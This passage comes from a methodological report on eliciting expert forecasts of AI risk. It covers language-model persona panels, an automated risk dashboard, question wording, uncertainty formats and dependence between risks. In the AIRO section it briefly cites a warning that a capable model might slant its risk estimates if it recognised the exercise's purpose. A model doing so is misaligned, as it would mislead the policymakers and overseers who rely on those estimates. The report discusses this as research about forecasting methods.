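2. The model, now acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to any persona.
3. Each persona reads the summary and revises its estimate. The organisers can repeat this step.
4. A formula combines the final estimates, usually by taking their mean or median.

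Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three sets of hacking tasks for which researchers had published the success rates of various AI systems. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the rest and asked it to estimate the missing figure. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average success rate of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

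When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three sets. Identifying the systems to the panel restored most of the accuracy. The models therefore used evidence well, but much of it was what they had learned about how strong other AI models are. That may not help them estimate how many criminals will adopt a new tool. These experiments also used a single round of estimates, so the high correlations don't show whether the mediator and the revisions improve accuracy.

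The ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The prompts asked for plausible ranges without specifying a probability, but anyone who treated the answers as 90% ranges would be overconfident.

Five personas are also much less diverse than five people. On the ransomware questions from SaferAI's larger exercise, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. The same persona running on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after mediation. The errors of personas that share a model are probably so highly correlated that, by the formula above, adding more of them helps little. Using models from several companies would help more.

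### How closely models match people

SaferAI asked its nine human experts and five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same questions about ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded when the researchers calculated total risk, and the human estimate of the increase in risk could be ten or more times higher than the simulated one.

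The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a stronger AI system than from a weaker one, although the prompt stated that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. Human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

Lorenz and Fritz used the same human answers but found a different pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated more additional attackers and attempts than the humans did when the AI system was highly capable, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed close to theirs. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so an analyst can't correct for it by raising all simulated estimates.

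One disagreement came from the wording of the question. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay a ransom (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The question was about the payment, but most personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. They found the problem by comparing the personas' answers with the human ones and reading the personas' reasoning. Without human experts in the study, they might have missed the error.

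Close agreement with a human panel shows that a model has understood the question and can roughly predict what such a panel would say, but not that either is right. Models learn from the same reports and articles that experts read and write, so they can repeat a profession's mistakes along with its knowledge. The human estimates are uncertain too. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one human panel's on average, while the two human panels were much further apart.

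### AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates that language models update every week. Four leading models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale, without personas or discussion. The dashboard shows the median of their estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with estimates from the four models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier put the chance at 2%. For a catastrophe by 2030, the models' figure was 0.47% and the experts' was 0.3%.

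The best argument for taking language models seriously is that one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. But that test scores predictions of near-term events, not of catastrophes decades away. Risk models also depend on conditional questions, such as how many attacks would succeed if criminals had a certain AI system. Alexander reports that the institute found language models significantly worse at conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts still consider them worse than top superforecasters.

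The AIRO panel also lacks balance. At launch, all four of its models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products are among the possible causes of the catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that a capable model might slant its answers if it recognised the purpose of the exercise. They add that policymakers may distrust a machine's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's.

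The institute describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human elicitation, and the evidence supports that role. Researchers can use a simulated panel to test the wording of questions before experts see them, and to find which estimates affect the total risk most, so that the experts can concentrate on those. They can also use it to identify when new evidence might justify bringing the experts back. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine risk models, far more than it could ask of human volunteers. It had language models produce them and one cybersecurity expert check every uplift figure for implausible values.

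## Writing the question and testing its wording

Two experts with the same view of the world can give different probabilities because they read a question differently. The average of their answers is then not an estimate for either reading. In surveys of AI researchers, seemingly minor changes in wording have shifted the answers by decades. Careful wording can ensure that experts are all estimating the same thing, though it can't make their estimates accurate.

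### What a usable question contains

A usable question specifies an observable quantity, a date, and any conditions the experts should assume. It also needs a resolution rule stating what source or measurement will settle the answer and how to treat awkward cases. Decision analysts test the wording by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but can't read the author's mind. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what a word means, the question isn't ready. Organisers can also give an outsider the question, the rule and a few invented outcomes, and check whether she judges each outcome as they do.

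In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the institute ruled that the order didn't count. An expert who thought the question covered any government intervention would have foreseen the event but received no credit for it.

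Some target questions, such as the malware question, will never be resolved. Question writers should still describe a measurement that would settle them in principle, such as how many of 100 criminal groups in the stated position would succeed. Doing so exposes choices that each expert would otherwise make separately, such as whether a group that gives up after a week has failed.

### Repairing a vague question

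Suppose the organisers start with "Will AI make cybercrime much worse?" They could repair it as follows:

1. Find something that somebody already counts. The FBI publishes the losses that victims of cyber-enabled crime report to it, which came to nearly $21 billion for 2025. The question becomes "How large will the losses reported to the FBI be?" Experts now estimate an amount and no longer have to guess what "much worse" means.
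2. Add a date: "How large will the losses reported to the FBI be for 2028?"
3. Write the resolution rule. The answer is the total in the FBI's first annual report covering 2028, in US dollars without adjustment for inflation. If the FBI has changed what it counts, the organisers drop the question.
4. Replace "Will AI make" with a condition that an outsider could check. One option is CyberGym, a test in which AI systems try to write working exploits for 1,507 software vulnerabilities. The condition could be that, by the end of 2027, a model that anyone can download has succeeded on at least 90% of them, according to the test's own published results.
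5. Ask for the 2028 losses twice, once assuming that a model has met the condition and once assuming that none has.

The new question is narrower than the old one because it leaves out victims who never report their losses. An expert might also expect higher losses in the first scenario for reasons unrelated to the model. The organisers may need several such questions to cover their original worry, but the answers are far more useful. On a similar pair of questions, LEAP's median expert expected reported losses for 2028 of $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly.

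### When will AI match people? Two wordings, two answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run some of the best-known experiments on the wording of AI questions. It surveys researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 wave with 738 respondents and an October 2023 wave with 2,778, and compares both with a 2016 survey.

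The researchers assigned questions at random, so the groups answering different versions should have held similar views. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of 774 gave forecasts for "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They were not:

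| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The occupation group had first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They had then named a job that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead people to give a later date for full automation. Also, only the task question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Because these differences occurred together, the surveys can't show which of them mattered. To find out, organisers would have to vary them one at a time, for example by giving some respondents the occupation question without the list of jobs.

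In a cleaner experiment within the same surveys, half the respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking for years produced earlier estimates in all three waves.

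Part of the gap may come from the curve the researchers fitted to each person's three answers. Someone who gives a 30% chance within 40 years hasn't given a date for 50%, so the researchers had to estimate that date from the curve.

The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. If those two waves had used different formats, a reader could have mistaken the change of format for a change of opinion. AI Impacts uses both formats in every wave and combines the answers, so the trends across its surveys are more trustworthy than the dates they forecast.

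Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that AI Impacts had run another wave in 2024 and would publish the results soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its LEAP panel about AI timelines. Before comparing dates from different surveys, a reader has to check that the events match. For example, if a survey asked when AI could do every desk job, an answer of 2047 would seem to confirm AI Impacts' estimate of 2047, even though the question left out most physical work.

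Surveys that use the same wording may still not be comparable. The survey in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) had 421 respondents, who answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the median in an earlier survey with the same definition was 2047. Most of the respondents who reported experience in AI had five years or less. Some of the 17-year difference must come from who answered and some from another year of AI progress, but nobody can say how much comes from each.

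### Examples, order and background material

Example figures can change people's estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Graduates who saw example odds of rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. The examples may have pulled people towards small numbers, or taught them how to express a belief they already held. Either way, answers to such a survey can't be taken as firm opinions. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less affected because they are used to working with numbers.

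Other wording changes make little difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and showed half of them an extra example of such research, about bias. The extra example didn't affect their answers.

The survey's three questions on human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment also produced fairly similar results. When asked about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. The share was lower, as expected, when the question covered only the next hundred years, at 41%. But it was 51% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, although one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. Because 661 people answered that version and 1,321 answered the general one, the difference between 51% and 47% could be due to random variation.

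Earlier questions can also act as anchors, as O'Hagan found with his training courses. Organisers can shuffle the questions for each expert, or at least for half the panel, and check whether the order affects the answers. Shuffling works less well when a question builds on the one before it.

Background material can anchor experts' estimates, but it is hard to leave out because experts need it. Saeri and colleagues asked the MIT Delphi panel to imagine that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. They left out details such as a percentage of GDP because experts might have anchored on a figure whose practical meaning was unclear to them. As a result, each expert could imagine a different set of policies. In the malware study, the 25% baseline made the experts' estimates comparable but may also have kept them close to 25%. Organisers could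 measure this effect by having half the panel make a first estimate before seeing the baseline.

### Conditions that people read differently

An expert who overlooks a condition in a question may give a sensible answer to a different question. In the ransomware exercise described earlier, most of the simulated experts overlooked that the question about payments concerned only victims who pay, which explained a gap between their estimates and the human ones. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly in *Scalable Delphi*, GPT-5.1's estimates came into line with the human ones. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human ones but rose to 1.7 times as high for the most capable AI system. The unclear condition had hidden a real disagreement about how much ransoms would rise as AI became more capable.

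Organisers can misread their own questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, even though they saw no chance that most of the panel would. The institute corrected the report to match the question.

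### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates of "catastrophic risk from AI" range from less than a tenth of a percent to more than half, largely because they concern different events.

| Exercise | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi | Dangerous AI capabilities cause more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale | Late 2030 | No new AI-specific safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
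| LEAP | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | 62% (median) |
| LEAP | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% (median) |
| LEAP | The same | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% (median) |

The effect of the definition is clearest in LEAP, where the same panel answered both questions in the same survey. The median expert gave the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 a 1% chance under slow progress and a 5% chance under rapid progress, but gave 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the same year a 62% chance. The more severe definition cut the estimate by a factor of 12 to 62. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 62% estimate didn't assume any particular rate of progress.

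The deadline explains much of the difference between LEAP's 62% and the MIT panel's 21.5%. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which puts the overall chance by that date at about 16%. The institute's summary could also mean that the overall chance by 2031 is 25%. The MIT figure is about as high, even though its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher and it covers only one of 24 risks.

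The other parts of the definitions offer some explanation. A loss of $100 billion is enough in both exercises, so the threshold of a million deaths may have played little part in the MIT panel's thinking. The MIT definition also includes intangible harms, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. LEAP requires a single event, whereas the MIT panellists may have added up losses over five years, in which case $20 billion a year would be enough. They gave one probability for all the ways of meeting the definition, so nobody can work out how much each contributed. Asking about deaths, money and intangible harm separately would have solved this but made the survey much longer.

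Some of the remaining differences are unrelated to definitions. The MIT panellists rated only risks they said they knew about, which may have raised their estimates. The MIT figure is also a mean, whereas LEAP's are medians. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the same answers on the probability of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence had a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. In 2022 the mean was 14% and the median was again 5%.

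The MIT and LEAP groups answered different questions, so nobody can separate the effects of panel and method in their results. Swapping even one question between the two exercises would help. Until that happens, readers can't treat the gap between 21.5% and 1% as a measure of how far the groups disagree.

### Piloting with think-aloud interviews

The easiest way to find bad wording is a think-aloud interview, in which someone who won't be on the panel answers the draft questions while explaining what she thinks each one means and how she is reaching her answer. The interviewer should prompt her to keep talking but not explain anything, since the real panellists will have nobody to ask. It is most valuable to catch questions that she misreads but answers confidently, because those answers would look like any others in the data.

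Saeri and colleagues interviewed six experts in this way about their scale of harm. The draft set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed this was too low, because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Under the draft wording, panellists could have given a probability near 100% for harm that was already happening. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the category below it ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither category. When a pilot leads to a change, organisers should test the new version too.

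AI Impacts also had test respondents talk through its survey, but some people still misunderstood it. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance that AI would reach a milestone by 2050 than by 2040. Others typed a calendar year when the question called for a number of years. The researchers discarded the impossible probabilities and converted the calendar years to numbers of years. An online form could flag both mistakes so that respondents can correct them before submitting.

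## Choosing how experts state their uncertainty

Once experts agree on what a question means, the organisers have to decide what numbers to ask for. An expert can express the same belief as a few quantiles, a chart or a range with a confidence level, but her answers may be inconsistent across these forms. Cooke's model uses fixed quantiles, the Sheffield framework lets experts give quartiles or place chips in bins, and the IDEA protocol uses four short questions.

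### Four formats for an uncertain quantity

Suppose the question is how many days a company will take to notice an intrusion.

With fixed quantiles, the organisers choose the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. She gives her 5% and 95% quantiles, then her median, the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The answers are easy to score because every expert's answers refer to the same probabilities.

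In bisection, the expert repeatedly splits a range into two parts that she considers equally likely. She starts with her median, say 40 days. The facilitator then asks her to suppose that the truth is below 40 and to split that range the same way, which gives a lower quartile of, say, 32. She does the same above 40 and gets an upper quartile of 52. The truth should now be as likely to fall between 32 and 52 as outside, and she can check this by asking herself which of the two she would rather bet on. Even odds are easier to imagine than a 5% chance, but quartiles don't show how low or high she thinks the true value could be.

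The chip method is more visual. The expert might, for example, spread 20 chips over a row of ten-day bins. Each chip is then worth 5%, so six chips on "30–40 days" mean a 30% chance. She can move chips until the shape looks right, but she can't give a bin a probability between zero and 5%.

In the four-step format, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies within that range. SaferAI used this format in its ransomware study. Murray and colleagues had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert would have had to give 200 numbers per round to answer everything. To reduce the work, they skipped any step of the attack that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

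### Rescaling a four-step answer

Experts who choose their own confidence levels produce ranges that an analyst can't compare directly. The usual remedy is to stretch or shrink every range to a common level. Say the expert's best guess is 40 days, her range is 30 to 60, and she is 60% confident in it. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5:

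lower limit = 40 − (40 − 30) × 1.5 = 25

upper limit = 40 + (60 − 40) × 1.5 = 70

This linear rule assumes that the chance of containing the true value grows in proportion to the width of the range, which would be true if the expert's distribution were flat on each side of her best guess and stopped at about 23 and 73 days. Most such distributions tail off gradually, so the range has to widen faster as the confidence level rises. If each side were shaped like half a bell curve, the multiplier would be 1.95 and the 90% range would run from about 20 to 79 days.

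Treating 25 and 70 as her 5% and 95% quantiles also requires assuming that the remaining 10% is split equally above and below the range. The rule can also give impossible values. For example, a best guess of 10 days with a range of 2 to 30 and 50% confidence gives a lower limit of about −4 days, which the analyst has to cut off at zero. The simplest safeguard is to show the expert her stretched range and ask whether she accepts it.

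### Asking for the probability of an event

Some questions ask for a probability instead of an amount. Hanea and colleagues recommend turning these into frequencies where possible, as with the 100 criminal groups in the malware question. The expert can then give a range for the frequency as she would for any other quantity.

The meaning of a range around a probability is unclear for a one-off event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2050. Hanea and colleagues would still ask experts for a range, because it may prompt them to think of reasons for a higher or lower figure, but would use only the best estimate in calculations. They admit that few studies have tested whether asking for a range helps. Users of Cooke's model are advised not to ask for such ranges at all.

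Visual aids can introduce errors of their own. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts marking probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts felt that the line gave them little guidance, and when they marked several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks for neatness.

### Which formats reduce overconfidence

Choosing more knowledgeable people doesn't eliminate overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges typically contain it about half the time. They asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university. People's ranges for their own subject were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained it no more often than their ranges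 for the other subject.

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the degree of overconfidence varied greatly with the format. People did worse when they gave a single 80% range than when they set each limit separately with 90% confidence, even though the two requests are equivalent, since both leave 10% on either side. In one such comparison, the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time with the single request and 57% with separate limits, which is still well short of 80%. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman thought that producing two estimates worked like considering the opposite of one's first opinion.

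People seem to be better at judging ranges than at producing them. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain. They then estimated that only about half of those ranges would contain the truth. In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a range contained the truth instead of producing the range.

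The four-step format uses this by having experts rate their confidence in each range after giving it. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the format in 2010 in three studies, each with 21 to 34 specialists. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted disease rates, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that across the studies combined, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

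Earlier studies had found much worse overconfidence, but they used different people and different questions. Two of the three studies directly compared the four-step format with one that set the confidence level in advance. The four-step format did better, though the data were compatible with anything from a negligible advantage to a large one.

Asking people to assign probabilities to bins that cover every possible value also works well. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran had the same people use this format, give 90% ranges, and give separate 5% and 95% quantiles. The ranges derived from the bins contained the truth significantly more often than those from the other two formats.

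Several research groups have found that people are less overconfident when they assign probabilities to given ranges than when they produce a range for a given probability. It is less certain how much any one format helps, and Hanea and colleagues list the best format among the field's open questions. Hit rates alone can't determine which format is best, because how informative the answers are also matters.

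### How the choice of bins changes the answer

The probability people give to an outcome depends partly on how the organisers divide the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. In five studies, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people's answers leaned towards giving every bin the same probability. They suggested that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

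The MIT Delphi asked panellists to spread 100 points over five levels of severity, of which catastrophe was the highest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert's answer is 80% her own belief and 20% an equal split. If she believes that catastrophe has a 4% chance, she will give it

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 points.

If the organisers divide the catastrophic level in two, making six levels, she will give the two halves 9.9 points in total, although her belief hasn't changed. If they ask only whether a catastrophe will happen, her answer rises further, to 13.2%, because an equal split between yes and no puts 50% on catastrophe.

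Splitting 100 points equally over five levels gives each level 20, which is close to the panel's average of 21.5 for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities. That doesn't show that the panellists were guessing. If they all leaned towards 20 to the same degree, an average above 20 would mean that their underlying beliefs also averaged more than 20. This bias would have raised estimates that were well below 20, so those need more caution, and it would have made the 24 risks look more alike than the panellists thought they were. Organisers could measure the effect by giving half the panel a different set of levels.

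### Very small probabilities

Format matters most when an event is very unlikely. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, example odds lowered college graduates' estimates of AI risk. The institute first asked 912 graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed graduates from the same sample the odds of events such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

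| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The new format cut the first estimate by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes another survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have judged small probabilities poorly, or they may have wanted to say that the risk was as low as the form allowed.

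The argument for the lower figures is that few people have a feel for the difference between 1% and one in a million, and examples may give them one. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the odds for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was only one guess, but it shows that an example can improve an estimate, and that examples can raise estimates as well as lower them.

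On the other side, a tiny probability needs very strong reasons behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a low risk may itself be wrong, so the full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose someone's reasons for dismissing extinction from AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if they were flawed. That possibility alone contributes 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is 300 times the survey's figure of 1 in 30 million.

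By this argument, 1 in 30 million is far too low for almost anyone to justify. But the 2% isn't a sound measure of public opinion either, since the same people abandoned it so readily. Most of them probably believed only that extinction was very unlikely, and the form determined which number they gave. The institute also changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which mattered more. A survey that gave four groups either percentages or odds, with or without examples, would show which had the larger effect.

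At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who had estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and 0.38% respectively. The format may affect them less than the public because they had debated the question for months. But even an effect thousands of times smaller than the one on the public could lower their estimates by a factor of 100.

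*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) sets out the institute's plans to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. Organisers who need small probabilities before those tests are done could use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up means an event is ten times less likely. *The Improbability Scale* proposes −log₁₀(p), which turns 2% into 1.7 and 1 in 30 million into 7.5. An expert could first choose the nearest whole step and then refine her answer. Organisers could space examples evenly along the scale so that no part of it looks like the expected answer.

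### Fitting a curve to the answers

Risk models usually need a whole distribution, so the analyst must fit a curve to the expert's few numbers. Murray and colleagues used beta distributions for probabilities. A beta distribution lies between 0 and 1, and two parameters control its shape. A computer searches for the parameters that best match the expert's answers.

For amounts, they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. Its peak is at m and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. They used each expert's best guess as the peak because people tend to report the value they think most likely.

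In the intrusion example, the peak is 40 days and the 5% and 95% quantiles are 25 and 70. The PERT curve that fits these numbers runs from about 18 to 94 days, so 95 days has zero probability in the model, even though the expert never mentioned a 94-day limit.

For losses, the result can depend on the part of the curve that the expert didn't specify. If an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the damage from an attack are $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, many curves match all three. One that ends at $50 million gives no chance of a loss above $100 million. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives a 1 in 2,000 chance. A curve on which the chance of exceeding a given loss halves each time the loss doubles beyond $10 million gives a 1 in 200 chance. For losses above $1 billion, the probabilities from the last two curves differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

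SaferAI's ransomware model shows how much the upper tail can matter. With the human experts' estimates, the mean total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very large losses pulled it up. An analyst in this position should rerun the model with another curve and report how far the mean moves. Asking experts directly for the chance of an extreme loss also helps.

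### Alternatives to probability

Some analysts think probability is the wrong way to express uncertainty about questions on which so little is known. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. For example, a die might have three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judged from the visible sides alone would give a single probability of 1/3.

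Lohn proposes describing an expert's view of catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance. In one study, a group worried about AI extinction gave it a 25% chance and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could be equally certain that catastrophe will happen, at 0.0005, and disagree only about the strength of the case against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn's brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it.

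Such answers are awkward to combine. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming.

Defenders of probability reply that people have to make decisions before better evidence is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which appeared before Lohn's brief, argued that risk managers routinely use imprecise, contested probabilities from experts and have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. A regulator who receives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] still has to decide how to treat the 0.996 that represents ignorance. Lohn's formula for converting the three numbers into a probability leaves ignorance out and gives 25%. Splitting the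 ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives about 50%. The regulator acts on a probability either way, and its size depends on the formula.

Probabilities are also easier to test against known answers. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate, and defends them mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of these measures, has praised them as a language for describing evidence. Organisers can get that benefit by adding Lohn's two questions to the written rationale while still using the probability in the risk model.

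## Asking how uncertain quantities depend on each other

Saeri and colleagues report at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of the 24 risks in the MIT Delphi. A policymaker might want to know the chance that at least one of those 18 catastrophes happens. If the risks are independent, that chance is at least 85%, because the chance that none happens is at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If the risks overlap as much as possible, so that the less likely catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does, the chance is 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

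The panel's answers can't narrow this range because the survey question published by MIT FutureTech covers one risk at a time, and the researchers did not estimate the joint probability. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because rapid AI progress or weak regulation could raise many of them together. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out dangerous, with a 19% chance of each catastrophe, or safe, with a 1% chance of each. Each catastrophe still has a 10% chance overall, but if the risks are independent within each world, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 85% to 57%.

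*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines two quantities as independent for an expert if learning the value of one would not change her beliefs about the other. Two experts can therefore disagree about dependence even when they agree about each quantity separately.

### Three ways to ask about dependence

Suppose an analyst needs to know how the number of criminal groups using a new AI tool relates to the average loss per attack. The experts first give a distribution for each quantity. The analyst can then ask about the connection in one of three ways:

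- **Direct correlation.** The expert gives a number from −1 (one is always high when the other is low) to 1 (they always rise together). Analysts usually ask for a rank correlation, which compares how high each quantity is within its own distribution.
- **Conditional quantile.** "Suppose the number of groups turns out to be at your 90% quantile. At which quantile do you expect the loss to be?" An answer of 50% means no correlation. An answer of 70% gives a rank correlation of (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.
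- **Chance of being above the median.** "Suppose the number of groups turns out to be above your median. What is the chance that the loss is above your median too?" An answer of 50% again means no correlation.

To turn the last answer into a correlation, the analyst has to assume a copula, which is a joint distribution of the two quantities' percentiles. It describes how the quantities move together without changing the distribution of either one. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, where the analyst converts each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve and assumes that the pairs of values follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation r. Clemen and Reilly (1999) used this copula with individual distributions of any shape, so a skewed distribution of losses can stay skewed. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), experts then need to supply only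 the individual distributions and a table of correlations.

Under a Gaussian copula, the chance P that one quantity is above its median, given that the other is, equals

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which means that r = sin(π × (P − 1/2)).

An answer of 75% gives a correlation of about 0.71, and an answer of 60% gives 0.31.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme outcomes. With a correlation of 0.71, the Gaussian copula gives a 27% chance that the loss is in its top 1% when the number of groups is in its top 1%. The Gumbel copula fits the same 75% answer at the median but links high values more strongly, and it gives 59%. An analyst worried about disasters should therefore ask about extremes directly. Werner and colleagues describe a method from insurance for doing this. Experts list possible causes of an extreme loss in one line of business. For each cause, they judge how likely it is to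 be present when such a loss occurs and how likely it is to produce an extreme loss in another line as well. The actuaries who tried the method found it easy.

### Which format people handle best

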